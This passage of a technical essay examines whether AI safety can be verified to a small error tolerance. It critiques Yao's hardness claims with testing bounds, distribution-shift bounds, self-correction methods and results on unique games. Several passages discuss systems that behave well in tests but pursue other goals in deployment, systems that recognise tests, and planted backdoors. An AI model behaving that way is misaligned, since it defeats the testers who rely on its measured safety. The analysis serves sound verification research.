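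Wherever the proofs apply, trying every input takes fewer runs than random testing. If epsilon is below $2^{-m}$, there are fewer than 1/epsilon inputs to try, while random testing takes about 3/epsilon runs. Each extra input bit halves the smallest nonzero error, which moves a tolerance of one in a billion further outside the theorems' range. Yao therefore gets the direction of the dependence on complexity wrong.

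Random tests can tell an error rate of 0 from one of at least $10^{-9}$ in a system of any size. Even a better proof therefore could not show that this gap question is coNP-hard, unless every problem in NP has a fast randomised algorithm.

Yao's wording, however, has no gap, so it describes the threshold question, which is PP-complete even at one in a billion and therefore probably harder than Yao's theorems state. But engineers never have to solve it if they don't mind whether a system passes when its error rate is between one and two in a billion.

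Yao's proof that the problem belongs to coNP also fails at larger sizes. The proof uses a single unsafe input as evidence that a system exceeds the tolerance. With 29 uniform input bits, one unsafe input gives an error rate of 1.86 in a billion, which is too high. With 30 bits, one unsafe input gives a rate of 0.93 in a billion, which is allowed, so the evidence must include two. With 40 bits, it must include 1,100.

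The paper's measure of complexity obscures some of this. Yao defines a system as having expressiveness $\mathrm{EXP}(m)$ if it can implement any Boolean function on a set of $m$ inputs. Here $m$ counts individual inputs, so it is at most $2^k$ for a system that reads $k$ bits, and a tester can check all $m$ inputs in $m$ runs. But the hardness proof needs a formula with $m$ variables, which has $2^m$ inputs.

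The same confusion affects Yao's estimate of how rare safe systems are. The press controller has eight possible inputs, so there are $2^8$, or 256, yes-or-no rules for moving the press. Yao's formula, with $m$ = 8 inputs, would give $2^{256}$.

### Padding with irrelevant inputs

We can build a large system from a small formula with $k$ variables by adding input bits that the system ignores until there are $n$ bits in total. This leaves the error rate unchanged. For example, with two extra bits the press has 32 inputs, four of them unsafe, so $p$ is still 1/8.

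The padded system has an error rate of either 0 or at least $2^{-k}$, whatever $n$ is. Padding therefore lets us choose how small the tolerance is relative to the system's size, so we can find where the hardness begins.

- If the tolerance is $1/n^2$, the formula can have at most $2\log_2 n$ variables, and a checker can go through all $n^2$ assignments.
- If the tolerance is $2^{-\sqrt n}$, the formula can have $\sqrt n$ variables. A formula with $k$ variables then needs only $k^2$ input bits, so the translation takes polynomial time and the check is coNP-complete. The same holds for $2^{-n^c}$ with any fixed $c$ between 0 and 1.

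The tolerance $2^{-(\log_2 n)^2}$ lies between these cases. A formula of length $L$ needs padding to about $2^{\sqrt L}$ input bits, so a polynomial-time checker would decide such formulas in $2^{O(\sqrt L)}$ steps, which the Satisfiability Hypothesis rules out. The stronger Exponential Time Hypothesis would have implied that the hardness begins as soon as the tolerance shrinks faster than every polynomial. That hypothesis is false, so the argument no longer works for tolerances that shrink only slightly faster than every polynomial.

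The table compares five tolerances. The middle columns show how many random tests are needed to tell, with 95% confidence, whether the error rate is 0 or at least the tolerance.

| Tolerance | Tests for $n$ = 100 | Tests for $n$ = 1,000 | Difficulty as $n$ grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1/n^2$ | 30,000 | 3 million | Randomised polynomial time |
| $10^{-9}$ | 3 billion | 3 billion | Constant number of tests |
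| $2^{-(\log_2 n)^2}$ | $6 \times 10^{13}$ | $2 \times 10^{30}$ | Not polynomial if the Satisfiability Hypothesis is true |
| $2^{-\sqrt n}$ | 3,000 | 10 billion | coNP-complete |
| $2^{-n}$ | $4 \times 10^{30}$ | $3 \times 10^{301}$ | coNP-complete |

The complexity class is a poor guide to the number of tests needed at any particular size. With 100 input bits, a tolerance of $2^{-\sqrt n}$ is about one in a thousand, and 3,000 tests are enough even though the problem is coNP-complete. A tolerance of one in a billion always takes billions of tests, which is more than many developers can run. In this sense Yao's death valley exists, but the number of tests grows in proportion to 1/epsilon, not exponentially with the size of the system.

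Rising stakes would push the tolerance down far enough for the hardness to apply only if the tolerance shrank exponentially in the number of input bits, and Yao's limit argument gives no rate. A system that reads 300 bits, which is less than 40 characters of text, has a smallest nonzero error of about $5 \times 10^{-91}$. If society keeps the expected damage per decision constant, the tolerance is inversely proportional to the damage that one failure can do. That damage would have to grow by a factor of $2 \times 10^{81}$ to lower the tolerance from one in a billion to $5 \times 10^{-91}$.

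A system that makes many decisions may realistically need a much smaller tolerance. If it makes 1,000 decisions per second and may fail only once in 1,000 years, it needs an error rate of about $3 \times 10^{-14}$. At that tolerance, Yao's proof would still cover only formulas with up to 44 variables, but random testing at 1,000 runs per second would take 3,000 years.

### Yao's other arguments for a nonzero tolerance

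Yao also proposes an "$\varepsilon$-Bound Inheritance Theorem" about how many settings of a network's weights are safe. According to the theorem, if the perfectly safe settings have measure zero (randomly chosen weights have probability 0 of being perfectly safe), then under certain conditions the settings within any tolerance also have measure zero.

The proof picks a number $\delta$ smaller than epsilon and wrongly treats the weight settings with error at most epsilon as a subset of those with error at most $\delta$, when the second set is a subset of the first. The theorem is also false under its own assumption that the error rate changes continuously with the weights. If one setting has an error rate below epsilon, so do all settings close enough to it, and these normally have a positive volume.

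For example, suppose a controller must stop the press whenever a sensor reading, uniform between 0 and 1, exceeds 1/2. Its one adjustable weight $\theta$ is the reading above which it stops the press. If we count every wrong decision as an error, the error rate is the distance from $\theta$ to 1/2. Only $\theta$ = 1/2 gives zero error, but every value from 0.49 to 0.51 is within a tolerance of 0.01. Yao's own experiment also contradicts the theorem, since 186 of 50,000 randomly chosen linear policies (0.372%) had a hazard probability below 0.01.

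Another argument, from cryptography, uses a pseudorandom function, whose outputs look random to anyone without its secret key. Yao describes a system that acts catastrophically when the first output bit of such a function is 1, and argues that finding a triggering input takes exponential effort. But about half of all inputs trigger the catastrophe, so ten random tests would miss it only about one time in a thousand. If the catastrophe instead required 100 output bits to all be 1, testing would miss it, but the error rate would be about $10^{-30}$, well within a tolerance of one in a billion.

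### Inputs that an adversary chooses

Yao anticipates the objection that worst-case complexity is a poor guide to practice, and replies that highly capable systems are optimisers that look for edge cases, "effectively turning every deployment into a worst-case scenario". A system might also behave well in tests and pursue other goals once people rely on it. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) supports the general point, arguing that safety research must bound the worst outcomes under partly adversarial conditions, and that a benchmark score of 99.9% is less informative than the 0.1% of cases that failed.

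This reply conflates two meanings of "worst case". In complexity theory, the worst case is the system that is hardest to check, while for an adversary it is the input on which a particular system fails. An adversary in deployment changes how often each input occurs, so the measured error rate may no longer apply, but the system is no harder to test on the original distribution.

We can calculate how much a certificate is still worth after such a change. Let $D(x)$ be the probability of input $x$ in testing and $D'(x)$ its probability in deployment. If no input is more than $k$ times as likely in deployment as it was in testing, the error rate in deployment is

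$$p' = \sum_{x\text{ unsafe}} D'(x) \;\le\; k \sum_{x\text{ unsafe}} D(x) = kp \;\le\; k\varepsilon.$$

Suppose the press was tested with a hand present one time in a hundred, and its error rate was 1/400. In a factory where a hand is present one time in ten, inputs with a hand are ten times as likely, so $k$ is 10. The bound is 1/40, which is exactly the new error rate. To guarantee an error rate of one in a billion with $k$ = 1,000, a tester must use a tolerance of one in a trillion. This takes 1,000 times as many tests, but the number still doesn't depend on the system's size.

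Some adversaries also have a limited $k$. If an attacker draws $T$ random inputs from the test distribution and uses the most harmful one, each input is at most $T$ times as likely to be used as it would be in a single draw, so $k$ is at most $T$. An attacker who tries a million inputs this way raises a failure probability of $10^{-15}$ to at most $10^{-9}$. The same bound applies to an AI system that considers a million random options and picks the worst.

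An adversary who can choose any input has no such limit. With $n$ uniform input bits, the adversary can raise the probability of one input from $2^{-n}$ to 1, so $k$ is $2^n$. The bound $k\varepsilon$ is then below 1 only if $\varepsilon$ is below $2^{-n}$, and a system within that tolerance has no unsafe inputs. Verifying that a system is safe against this adversary is therefore as hard as verifying zero error. This is the strongest form of Yao's argument, and it holds whether the required tolerance is one in a hundred or one in a billion.

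But an adversary still has to find the unsafe input. If a formula has just one solution, finding it is as hard for an attacker as for a verifier with the same information and computing power. The hardness result is most worrying when the attacker has an advantage, such as having planted the failure during training. The system may also have an advantage if it can recognise a test. An input that reliably shows the system is in deployment may have had a probability of 0 in testing, in which case no finite $k$ is large enough.

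A failed search is also weak evidence of safety, because a later attacker may search better. *Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) makes this point about adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to cause an error. If an attack finds none, this shows only that the attack failed. The paper also states that any complete verifier must take exponential time on some families of networks. Nobody has proved this, and a proof would also show that P and NP are different.

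### Tests that the system's designer knows in advance

Other recent papers reach conclusions similar to Yao's using different theorems. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) cites results that checking a nontrivial property over a feed-forward network's entire input domain is NP-hard. This check again allows no error. The paper acknowledges that some restricted systems and properties may be easy to verify, and concludes only that a general procedure for certifying alignment in open-ended deployment is unlikely.

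Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, goes further and argues that practical, bounded checks don't avoid the problem. The paper is mainly about programs that may run forever and can rewrite themselves. For such programs, Rice's theorem makes every nontrivial question about input-output behaviour undecidable. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that a checker can decide whether one fixed, finite system is safe, but proves that no algorithm can decide in general whether a safety property will still hold after the system's next modification.

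The part on practical checks defines a "bounded verification scheme". At each stage $t$, an algorithm computes a finite set of test inputs $O(t)$, and the verdict depends only on how the current version of the system behaves on those inputs. The scheme is "faithful" if it certifies every system that behaves correctly on all of $O(t)$. For any faithful scheme, Gumbau Mezquita constructs a sequence of systems in which the version at stage $t$ is safe on $O(t)$ and unsafe on every other input, so every version passes its check but violates the safety property.

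The construction works because the designer knows the tests in advance. If the tester instead drew random tests after the system was finished, the first one would almost certainly expose the fault. For example, if the inputs have 64 bits and $O(t)$ contains a billion of them, the system is safe on only one input in 18 billion.

The theorem also involves no probability distribution and no error rate. A single failure among infinitely many inputs counts as a violation, so the result covers only zero error, not a tolerance of one in a billion. Gumbau Mezquita acknowledges elsewhere in the paper that probabilistic methods are blocked "at the level of exact guarantees", which does not rule out guarantees that allow some error.

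Even so, the paper dismisses a scheme that certifies each version of a system at 99.9% confidence before allowing the next modification. It supports this dismissal with a proposition in which the tests at stage $t$ are the inputs 0 through $t$. Passing a fixed list of tests gives no statistical confidence about the other inputs, because such confidence levels depend on random sampling.

With random tests, a tester can certify even an endless series of versions. The tester allows version $t$ a risk of $\delta/(t(t+1))$ of passing when its error rate is epsilon or more. Over all versions, these risks add up to $\delta$, and version $t$ needs

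$$\frac{\ln\left(t(t+1)/\delta\right)}{\varepsilon}$$

safe tests in a row. With a total risk of 5%, the thousandth version needs about 17/epsilon tests, less than six times as many as a single version would need on its own.

The tester must draw new inputs for each version, from a distribution that matches deployment, and the system must not be able to recognise the tests. The system must also wait for the result before acting. As Gumbau Mezquita points out, a system that starts acting as soon as it has modified itself runs uncertified for at least as long as the check takes. At a tolerance of one in a billion and 1,000 tests per second, the thousandth version would have to wait more than six months.

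## For which systems must any error be a large one?

For some kinds of system, the error rate is always either 0 or at least some positive number $b$. Any test that can distinguish these two cases therefore also determines whether the error is exactly zero. If about $3/b$ random tests in a row are safe, we can conclude at 95% confidence that the system never fails on the tested distribution.

This doesn't contradict the lower bound for black-box testing, because the proof of that bound places the failures in a small random set of inputs, and a system of this kind can't fail on only a small set of inputs. But the tester has to know in advance that the system is of this kind, usually from reading the code or from a mathematical fact about the task.

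### Failures that depend on a few input bits

Suppose a system fails exactly when at least one condition on a list holds, and each condition involves at most $k$ input bits. Any condition that can hold does so for at least one of the $2^k$ settings of its bits. If inputs are uniformly random, the error rate is therefore either 0 or at least $2^{-k}$, regardless of how many bits the system reads or how long the list is. Akmal and Williams's algorithm for formulas with short clauses relies on the same fact.

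For $k = 20$, the smallest nonzero error is 1 in 1,048,576. Ruling it out takes about 3.1 million tests at 95% confidence, or 4.8 million at 99%. At 1,000 tests per second, the 3.1 million tests take 52 minutes.

A rail yard controller might read 1,000 bits, with the command to each switch motor depending on at most 18 of them. A rule such as "motor 12 never runs while track section 7 or 8 is occupied" adds at most two more bits, so $k$ is 20. But $k$ can be large even when the rule is short. The rule "the press never moves while a hand is present" mentions only two things, but whether the press moves could depend on every input bit.

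If a system fails whenever any one of its short conditions holds, any error it has must be large. The systems that make the zero-error question hard also consist of short conditions, namely clauses with three literals, but they fail only when all the clauses hold at once, so a failure can depend on every variable.

If the bits are independent but not uniform, the smallest nonzero error is the probability of the rarest setting of $k$ bits. For the press, where a hand is present one time in a hundred, the rarest setting of the three bits has probability 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/100 = 1/400, which is the faulty controller's error rate. If the bits depend on each other, there may be no useful minimum.

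### Polynomials

Two different polynomials of low degree disagree on almost all inputs. By the Schwartz–Zippel lemma, a polynomial of degree $d$ over a finite field with $q$ elements, such as the whole numbers modulo a prime $q$, equals 0 on at most a fraction $d/q$ of inputs unless it is identically zero.

With one variable, this holds because a polynomial of degree $d$ has at most $d$ roots. With more variables, pick one, $x$, and let $x^j$ be its highest power in the polynomial. The factor that multiplies $x^j$ is a polynomial of degree at most $d - j$ in the other variables, so by induction it is 0 with probability at most $(d-j)/q$. If it isn't 0, fixing the other variables leaves a polynomial of degree $j$ in $x$ alone, which is 0 with probability at most $j/q$. The two bounds add up to $d/q$.

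To check whether two programs compute the same polynomial, a tester runs both on random inputs and compares the results. Suppose a programmer has replaced $(x+y)^2$ with $x^2 + y^2$. The difference is $2xy$, which has degree 2. Modulo 101, it is 0 on 201 of the 10,201 inputs, just under the lemma's limit of 2/101, so one random test exposes the mistake with 98% probability. If the difference has degree 1,000 and the prime is $2^{61} - 1$, one test misses the mistake with probability less than $10^{-15}$.

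The lemma covers equations, but most safety requirements are inequalities. For example, the polynomial $x^2 - 10^{-12}$ has degree 2 and violates the requirement "never negative" only when $x$ is within a millionth of 0. If $x$ is uniform between −1 and 1, the probability of a violation is one in a million, and a smaller constant would make it lower.

The lemma also needs inputs from a large field. On bits, the bound $d/q$ becomes $d/2$, which is at least 1, and so uninformative, once the degree is 2 or more. For example, the polynomial $x(1-x)$ is 0 at both 0 and 1, although it isn't the zero polynomial. So we can't settle whether a formula has a solution by turning it into a polynomial and testing that polynomial at random points of a large field.

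### Outputs that change at a bounded rate

For inequalities on real numbers, a limit on how fast the output changes can guarantee a minimum error rate. A function has Lipschitz constant $L$ if its output never changes by more than $L$ times the distance between two inputs. If the output exceeds a safety limit by $\Delta$ at some input, it stays above the limit at every input closer than $\Delta/L$. The unsafe inputs therefore fill a ball of radius $r = \Delta/L$, which in $n$ dimensions has the volume

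$$\frac{\pi^{n/2}}{\Gamma(n/2 + 1)}\, r^n,$$

where $\Gamma(n/2+1)$ is the factorial of $n/2$ when $n$ is even.

A controller might read $n$ sensor values, each between 0 and 1, and set a speed that changes by at most 10 millimetres per second per unit of distance between inputs. If we want to rule out any input that makes the speed exceed the limit by 1 millimetre per second, the radius is 0.1.

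| Sensor values | Share of inputs in the ball | Tests at 95% confidence | Tests if the ball is centred on a corner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.1% | 96 | 382 |
| 4 | 0.05% | 6,071 | 97,130 |
| 10 | 2.6 × $10^{-10}$ | 12 billion | 12 trillion |
| 1,000 | 3 × $10^{-1886}$ | $10^{1886}$ | $10^{2187}$ |

The last column matters because the worst input often lies at the edge of the allowed range. *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli, 2025) uses the volume of the full ball to bound how far the lowest of $N$ sampled outputs can be from the true minimum. This is correct only if the ball lies inside the input region, but a linear function reaches its minimum at a corner, where part of the ball lies outside. *An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule* (Aguilar Martín, 2026) gives the correction for a box with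 $n$ dimensions, where at least $1/2^n$ of the ball's volume remains after clipping.

A black-and-white image of 32 by 32 pixels has about a thousand dimensions. Larger violations can still fill only a tiny fraction of an input space that size. Even if we measure distance by the largest change in any one pixel, so that the ball becomes a cube, the output would have to stay unsafe across 98.6% of every pixel's range for the cube to fill a millionth of the space.

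An error in a system that takes text as input need not be a large one either. One word, such as "not", can reverse the meaning of a sentence, so there may be no useful limit on how much the right output changes between texts that differ by one word. Even if a failure on a 1,000-token prompt, with a vocabulary of 50,000, persisted whichever one token we changed and whatever we replaced it with, it would cover only about one such prompt in $10^{4691}$.

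Marzari and colleagues acknowledge that their volume bound can be too loose to be useful in high dimensions or when $L$ is large. They replace it with an estimate based on the gap between the lowest and second-lowest sampled outputs. This assumes that outputs become rarer in a regular way as they approach the minimum. The estimate would not change if there were an isolated dip that no sample hit.

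For control systems with few variables, the tester can use a grid instead of random inputs. *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (2026) describes how finitely many grid points and a Lipschitz constant can guarantee zero violations with no statistical risk. Each tested point must be safe by a margin large enough to cover the inputs around it. If each sensor value must be within 0.1 of a tested one, two sensors require 25 points, but 1,000 sensors require $5^{1000}$, or about $10^{699}$. *Sample Efficient Certification of Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions* (2025) reports the same exponential growth for a method that certifies controllers from random samples.

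Both approaches need a valid value of $L$. Comparing the outputs at pairs of sampled inputs gives only a lower bound on $L$, because the steepest part of the function may lie between the samples. *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability* (2026) notes that tight constants are rarely available for learned controllers and that sampled estimates generally aren't valid upper bounds. A check that relies on such an estimate can still miss a rare failure, because the function is likely to be unusually steep there.

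Ordinary programs often have no finite $L$, because an "if" statement can change the output abruptly. Aguilar Martín shows the consequences with a simulated cart that a planner steers using a model of the cart's motion. The model is exact except that it omits a wall. When the wall is at its farthest position, only 0.24% of random drives reach it, so a test of 40 drives fails to detect the omission 91% of the time. The planner steered the cart into the wall in all 20 episodes and earned an average reward of 0.94, compared with 17.77 for a planner whose model included the wall.

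For models with a Lipschitz constant of at most 5.77, Aguilar Martín proves that the random drives can rule out an error as large as the missing wall, but only in the region the drives cover well. Just 1.9% of the planner's queries to its model fell in that region.

### Self-testing and self-correction

Manuel Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld showed in 1990 that when a task has the right structure, we can turn a program that is right on most inputs into one that, on every input, is right with high probability. The new program only has to run the old one several times.

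Their simplest example is a linear function on bits, which outputs whether the number of 1s in some fixed set of positions is odd. Write $x \oplus y$ for the string that has a 1 wherever $x$ and $y$ differ. A function $f$ is linear if

$$f(x \oplus y) = f(x) \oplus f(y)$$

for all $x$ and $y$. Suppose a program $g$ should compute such a function but gives the wrong answer on 1% of inputs. On those inputs, running $g$ again gives the same wrong answer. The corrector instead picks a random string $r$ and computes

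$$g(x \oplus r) \oplus g(r).$$

If both runs are right, the result is $f(x) \oplus f(r) \oplus f(r) = f(x)$. Taken on its own, each of the strings $r$ and $x \oplus r$ is uniformly random, whatever $x$ is, so each run is wrong with probability 1%. The result is therefore wrong with probability at most 2%. Repeating this with new random strings and taking the majority answer soon makes errors very unlikely:

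| Votes | Runs of $g$ | Chance of a wrong answer, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2% |
| 3 | 6 | 0.12% |
| 5 | 10 | 0.008% |
| 15 | 30 | 1.5 in 10 billion |

These limits hold for every input, including one that an adversary chooses, because the adversary can't predict $r$. By contrast, certifying an uncorrected program to an error rate of one in a billion takes 3 billion tests and covers only random inputs.

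The corrector works only if $g$ is close to a linear function, and a self-test can check this without knowing any right answers. It picks random strings $x$ and $y$ and checks whether $g(x \oplus y) = g(x) \oplus g(y)$. As *A Theory for Probabilistic Polynomial-Time Reasoning* (2026) explains, a program that differs from every linear function on a fraction $\varepsilon$ of inputs fails this check with probability at least proportional to $\varepsilon$. Later work by Mihir Bellare and colleagues showed that the probability is at least $\varepsilon$ itself. So 300 successful checks, or 900 runs of $g$, show at 95% confidence that $g$ is within 1% of some linear function. (This check later became a building block of probabilistically checkable proofs.)

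*Some Applications of Coding Theory in Computational Complexity* points out that a program with a few mistakes can pass the self-test. The corrector then removes the effect of those mistakes. The program might also be close to the wrong linear function. But two different linear functions disagree on exactly half of all inputs, so the corrected program's smallest possible nonzero error is 1/2. If it computes the wrong function, the chance that it matches trusted answers on ten random inputs is about one in a thousand.

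The function doesn't have to be easy to compute. *Security, Fault Tolerance, and Communication Complexity in Distributed Systems* (2021) describes Richard Lipton's observation that the method works for the permanent, a #P-complete function of an $n \times n$ table of numbers. To find the permanent of a table $A$, the corrector picks a random table $R$ and runs the program on $A + R$, $A + 2R$ and so on up to $A + (n+1)R$, working modulo a large enough prime. Each of these tables is uniformly random on its own. The permanent of $A + tR$ is a polynomial in $t$ of degree at most $n$, so these $n + 1$ values determine it, and setting $t = 0$ gives the permanent of $A$.

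For a 20 × 20 table, each attempt takes 21 runs of the program. If the program is wrong on 1% of tables, an attempt fails at most 21% of the time, and the most common answer from 31 attempts is wrong less than 1% of the time.

### Learned systems with this structure

Shallow decision trees come closest to the case of short conditions. A tree that tests at most ten bits of each input produces each of its possible outputs with probability at least 1/1,024 on uniform inputs. But anyone who has the tree can read off its outputs, and practical models often combine many trees. The sum of 100 trees of depth 6 can depend on 600 bits, so any nonzero error is only guaranteed to be at least $2^{-600}$. In most neural networks, every output can depend on every input.

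Designers can give a network a known Lipschitz constant by limiting how fast each layer's output can change. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) scaled such image classifiers to between one and two billion parameters. The volume argument is still impractical for images, but a known constant allows a guarantee around one input at a time. If the highest score leads by $m$ and no score can change faster than $L$, the classification is the same at every input closer than $m/(2L)$. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) explains that such a certificate takes only one run of the network. The certificate guarantees that the answer is stable, but the answer may still be wrong.

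A bounded rate of change also doesn't make the zero-error question easy in general. In Wurm's network, which counts satisfied clauses, the output changes at a moderate rate and the question is still coNP-complete. The unsafe region around a solution has a guaranteed size, but its share of the input space shrinks exponentially as the number of variables grows.

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, apply self-correction to learned models that may contain a backdoor, a hidden fault that an attacker can trigger. Their method uses random examples to check that the model is accurate on average, without searching for the backdoor. It assumes that the correct answers nearly follow a simple rule, but the model can be of any kind.

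The simplest case is a correct rule that is linear in $n$ real inputs. The corrector for bits doesn't carry over directly, because subtracting a random point from the input can land outside the allowed range. Goldwasser and colleagues instead choose two random points on a line through the input, so that each point on its own is uniform over the whole range. They run the model on both, extrapolate linearly from the two outputs to estimate the value at the input, and take the median over many repetitions. The number of runs doesn't depend on $n$, but the method amplifies small inaccuracies. In the basic version, an answer accurate to within $\delta$ requires a model accurate to within $\delta/(20n)$ on most inputs.

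For polynomials of degree $d$, errors grow by a factor of up to about $(nd^2)^d$, and a method that can only query the model can't avoid growth of this kind. In a ball of radius 1 in 1,000 dimensions, the polynomial $1 - |x|^2$ is 1 at the centre but less than 0.032 on all but about one in ten million points, because nearly all the volume lies close to the surface. A model that always outputs 0 is therefore almost right nearly everywhere, whether the correct rule is this polynomial or the constant 0. Running the model can't show whether the correct value at the centre is 1 or 0.

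A third method covers yes-or-no rules on $n$ uniform bits, such as decision trees of depth $\log_2 n$. It uses the suspect model only to find which combinations of bits matter, then estimates their weights from fresh, correctly labelled examples. This is faster than the best known ways to learn such a rule from scratch. But the model's error rate must be at most on the order of $1/n^2$, or about one in a million for 1,000 bits, and many useful models would have a higher error rate.

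Computers can now search for these structures automatically. Erata, Paradise and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Randomized Reductions*, built a tool that looks for formulas expressing a function's value at one input through its values at random inputs. It found them for 43 of 80 mathematical functions, and for 64 when language-model agents suggested which inputs to use. One is the sigmoid $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$, a common component of neural networks. If $a$ is its value at $x + r$ and $b$ its value at $r$, the formula can be written as

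$$\sigma(x) = \frac{a(1-b)}{a(1-b) + b(1-a)}.$$

A formula for one component doesn't give us a formula for a network with thousands of components. Correcting an image classifier or a chatbot this way would require a rule that relates the right answer for one image or prompt to the right answers for random others. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether such rules exist for broader kinds of real-world data.

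## When is zero error the easier case to check?

Zero error is easier to check than a small error when the task is to satisfy many constraints and each choice forces others. A checker can follow the forced choices until it reaches a perfect solution or a contradiction. If the solution is allowed to break even 1% of the constraints, the problem can become NP-hard, even with a wide gap between good and bad cases.

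### One fixed system or a search

A wide gap rules out this reversal for the error rate of one fixed system, because random tests are then enough.

Without a gap, zero error can be the easier case even for a fixed system. Suppose a system fails whenever at least one condition on a list holds, and each condition is an AND of any number of literals, such as "$s$ AND $h$ AND NOT $g$". The error rate is 0 only if every condition contradicts itself by requiring some bit to be both 0 and 1, which a checker can see in one reading. Deciding whether the error rate is at most 1/2 is PP-complete, because the conditions overlap and the exact rate depends on all the overlaps. (For general circuits, even the zero-error question is coNP-complete.)

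With a wide gap, the reversal appears only in searches. In the first three searches below, a candidate solution's error rate is the fraction of constraints it breaks. Measuring it takes one pass through the constraints, whatever the tolerance. Deciding whether any good candidate exists is the hard part.

| Problem | Question | Zero error | Small error, with a wide gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of failure conditions | How often does this system fail? | Polynomial time | Random tests suffice |
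| Linear equations modulo 2 | Does a good assignment exist? | Polynomial time | NP-hard |
| Unique games | Does a good labelling exist? | Polynomial time | NP-hard |
| Linear classifiers | Does a good classifier exist? | Polynomial time | NP-hard |
| Markov chain | How likely is this system to fail? | Polynomial time | Polynomial time |
| Probabilistic automaton | Can some input sequence make it fail? | Polynomial time | Undecidable |

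### Linear equations

In arithmetic modulo 2, a sum is 0 if it is even and 1 if it is odd. *Approximating E3-LIN is NP-Hard* (2016) gives an example with four equations:

$$\begin{aligned} v + x + y &= 1 \\ v + w + y &= 0 \\ v + w + z &= 1 \\ v + x + z &= 1 \end{aligned}$$

Elimination adds equations together to remove variables. Adding the first two gives $w + x = 1$, and adding the last two gives $w + x = 0$. No assignment satisfies both, so none satisfies all four equations. On any system, elimination runs in polynomial time and either finds a perfect assignment or reaches a contradiction like this one.

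But the contradiction doesn't show which equation is wrong. Setting $x$ and $z$ to 1 and the rest to 0 satisfies all but the last equation, and setting only $z$ to 1 satisfies all but the first. For each of the other two equations, some assignment violates only that equation, so any one of the four could be the mistake.

If only one equation in 1,000 is wrong, the checker can leave out each equation in turn and run elimination 1,000 times. If ten are wrong, there are about $2.6 \times 10^{23}$ sets of ten to try. Ignoring the errors doesn't work either, because elimination mixes them into everything it derives. If each equation is wrong with probability 1%, independently of the others, a sum of $k$ equations is right with probability

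$$\frac{1 + 0.98^k}{2}.$$

This is 57% for a sum of 100 equations and 50.002% for a sum of 500, which is practically a coin flip.

Johan Håstad proved in *Some Optimal Inapproximability Results* (2001) that no other fast method can do much better in general, unless P equals NP. For any constant $\delta$ above 0, however small, it is NP-hard to distinguish these two kinds of system, even when every equation has three variables:

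- Some assignment satisfies at least a fraction $1 - \delta$ of the equations.
- No assignment satisfies more than a fraction $1/2 + \delta$.

A random assignment satisfies half of the equations on average. If P and NP are different, no polynomial-time algorithm can reliably satisfy even 51% of the equations in systems where 99% can be satisfied. This limit doesn't apply when all the equations can be satisfied, because Gaussian elimination solves those systems in polynomial time.

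Håstad's theorem covers the worst case, where the wrong equations may be anywhere. The problem also seems hard when the errors are random. The best-known algorithm for that case, by Avrim Blum, Adam Kalai and Hal Wasserman, takes about $2^{n/\log n}$ steps for $n$ variables. Some cryptographic systems rely on this random-error version being hard.

### Unique games

In a unique game, each object in a set needs a label, and there are constraints between pairs of objects. *Optimal Algorithms and Hardness for Max-Cut in Bounded Degree Graphs* (2026) defines each constraint as a one-to-one matching between the labels of the two objects, so once one object has a label, the constraint allows exactly one label for the other.

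Suppose machines A, B and C must each run in time slot 0, 1 or 2, where slot 0 follows slot 2. B must run one slot after A, C one slot after B, and A one slot after C. If A takes slot 0, B must take slot 1 and C must take slot 2, which satisfies the last constraint. If A must instead run two slots after C, every choice of slot for A leads to a contradiction, so the best schedule breaks one of the three constraints.

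For any unique game, the checker can pick an object, try each of its labels and follow the constraints. With $R$ labels, it needs at most $R$ tries for each connected group of objects, so it finds a perfect labelling quickly if there is one.

If 1% of the constraints are wrong at random, a chain of 100 constraints has only a 37% chance of containing no mistakes. Different routes to the same object then suggest different labels, and the checker can't identify the right one. Sanjeev Arora and colleagues showed in 2008 that unique games in which nearly all constraints can be satisfied remain easy on expander graphs, where every group of objects has many links to the rest.

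In 2002, Subhash Khot conjectured that the nearly perfect case is NP-hard in general. Many complexity theorists doubted it. In 2018, Khot, Dor Minzer and Muli Safra completed a proof of a weaker version. This weaker version implies that it is NP-hard to distinguish games where half of the constraints can hold at once from games where almost none can.

OpenAI's AI proved the full Unique Games Conjecture in *The Unique Games Theorem*, a paper dated 23 September 2026. OpenAI released the paper on 6 October with hundreds of other results from an internal model, and announced the release in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. According to the abstract in *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), for any constants $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ between 0 and 1/2, there is a polynomial-time reduction from 3-SAT to unique games with a fixed set of labels. If the formula has a solution, some labelling satisfies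 at least a fraction $1 - \varepsilon$ of the constraints; otherwise, no labelling satisfies more than a fraction $\delta$.

If both constants are 1%, this means it is NP-hard to tell whether the best labelling satisfies at least 99% of the constraints or at most 1%. Such games must have at least 100 labels, because with $R$ labels a random labelling satisfies a fraction $1/R$ of the constraints on average.

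In *What the Machine Invented*, Xie (2026) explains that the labels in the proof are bit strings and each constraint fixes the XOR of two labels. The games are therefore systems of linear equations with two unknowns per equation, so Gaussian elimination would solve the zero-error case here too.

The proof has to turn formulas with a solution into nearly perfect games without making the games built from other formulas nearly satisfiable. It encodes the labels and uses random noise to catch labellings that don't come from a valid encoding. According to Xie, the new ingredient is a nonlinear decoder. The noise rarely changes the decoder's output, but any large enough family of linear functions detects the noise at least one time in eight. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) quotes Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, calling the code "completely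 new" and "bizarre". A formal version in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, covers the full statement and proves Håstad's theorem on linear equations from scratch.

The theorem doesn't imply that unique games of practical size are hard. Xie notes that the number of labels and the exponent in the reduction's running time grow like a tower of powers as the noise gets weaker. In 2010, Arora, Boaz Barak and David Steurer found an algorithm that takes about $2^{n^c}$ steps, where $c$ approaches 0 as the fraction of constraints that the best labelling breaks approaches 0.

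### Two channels

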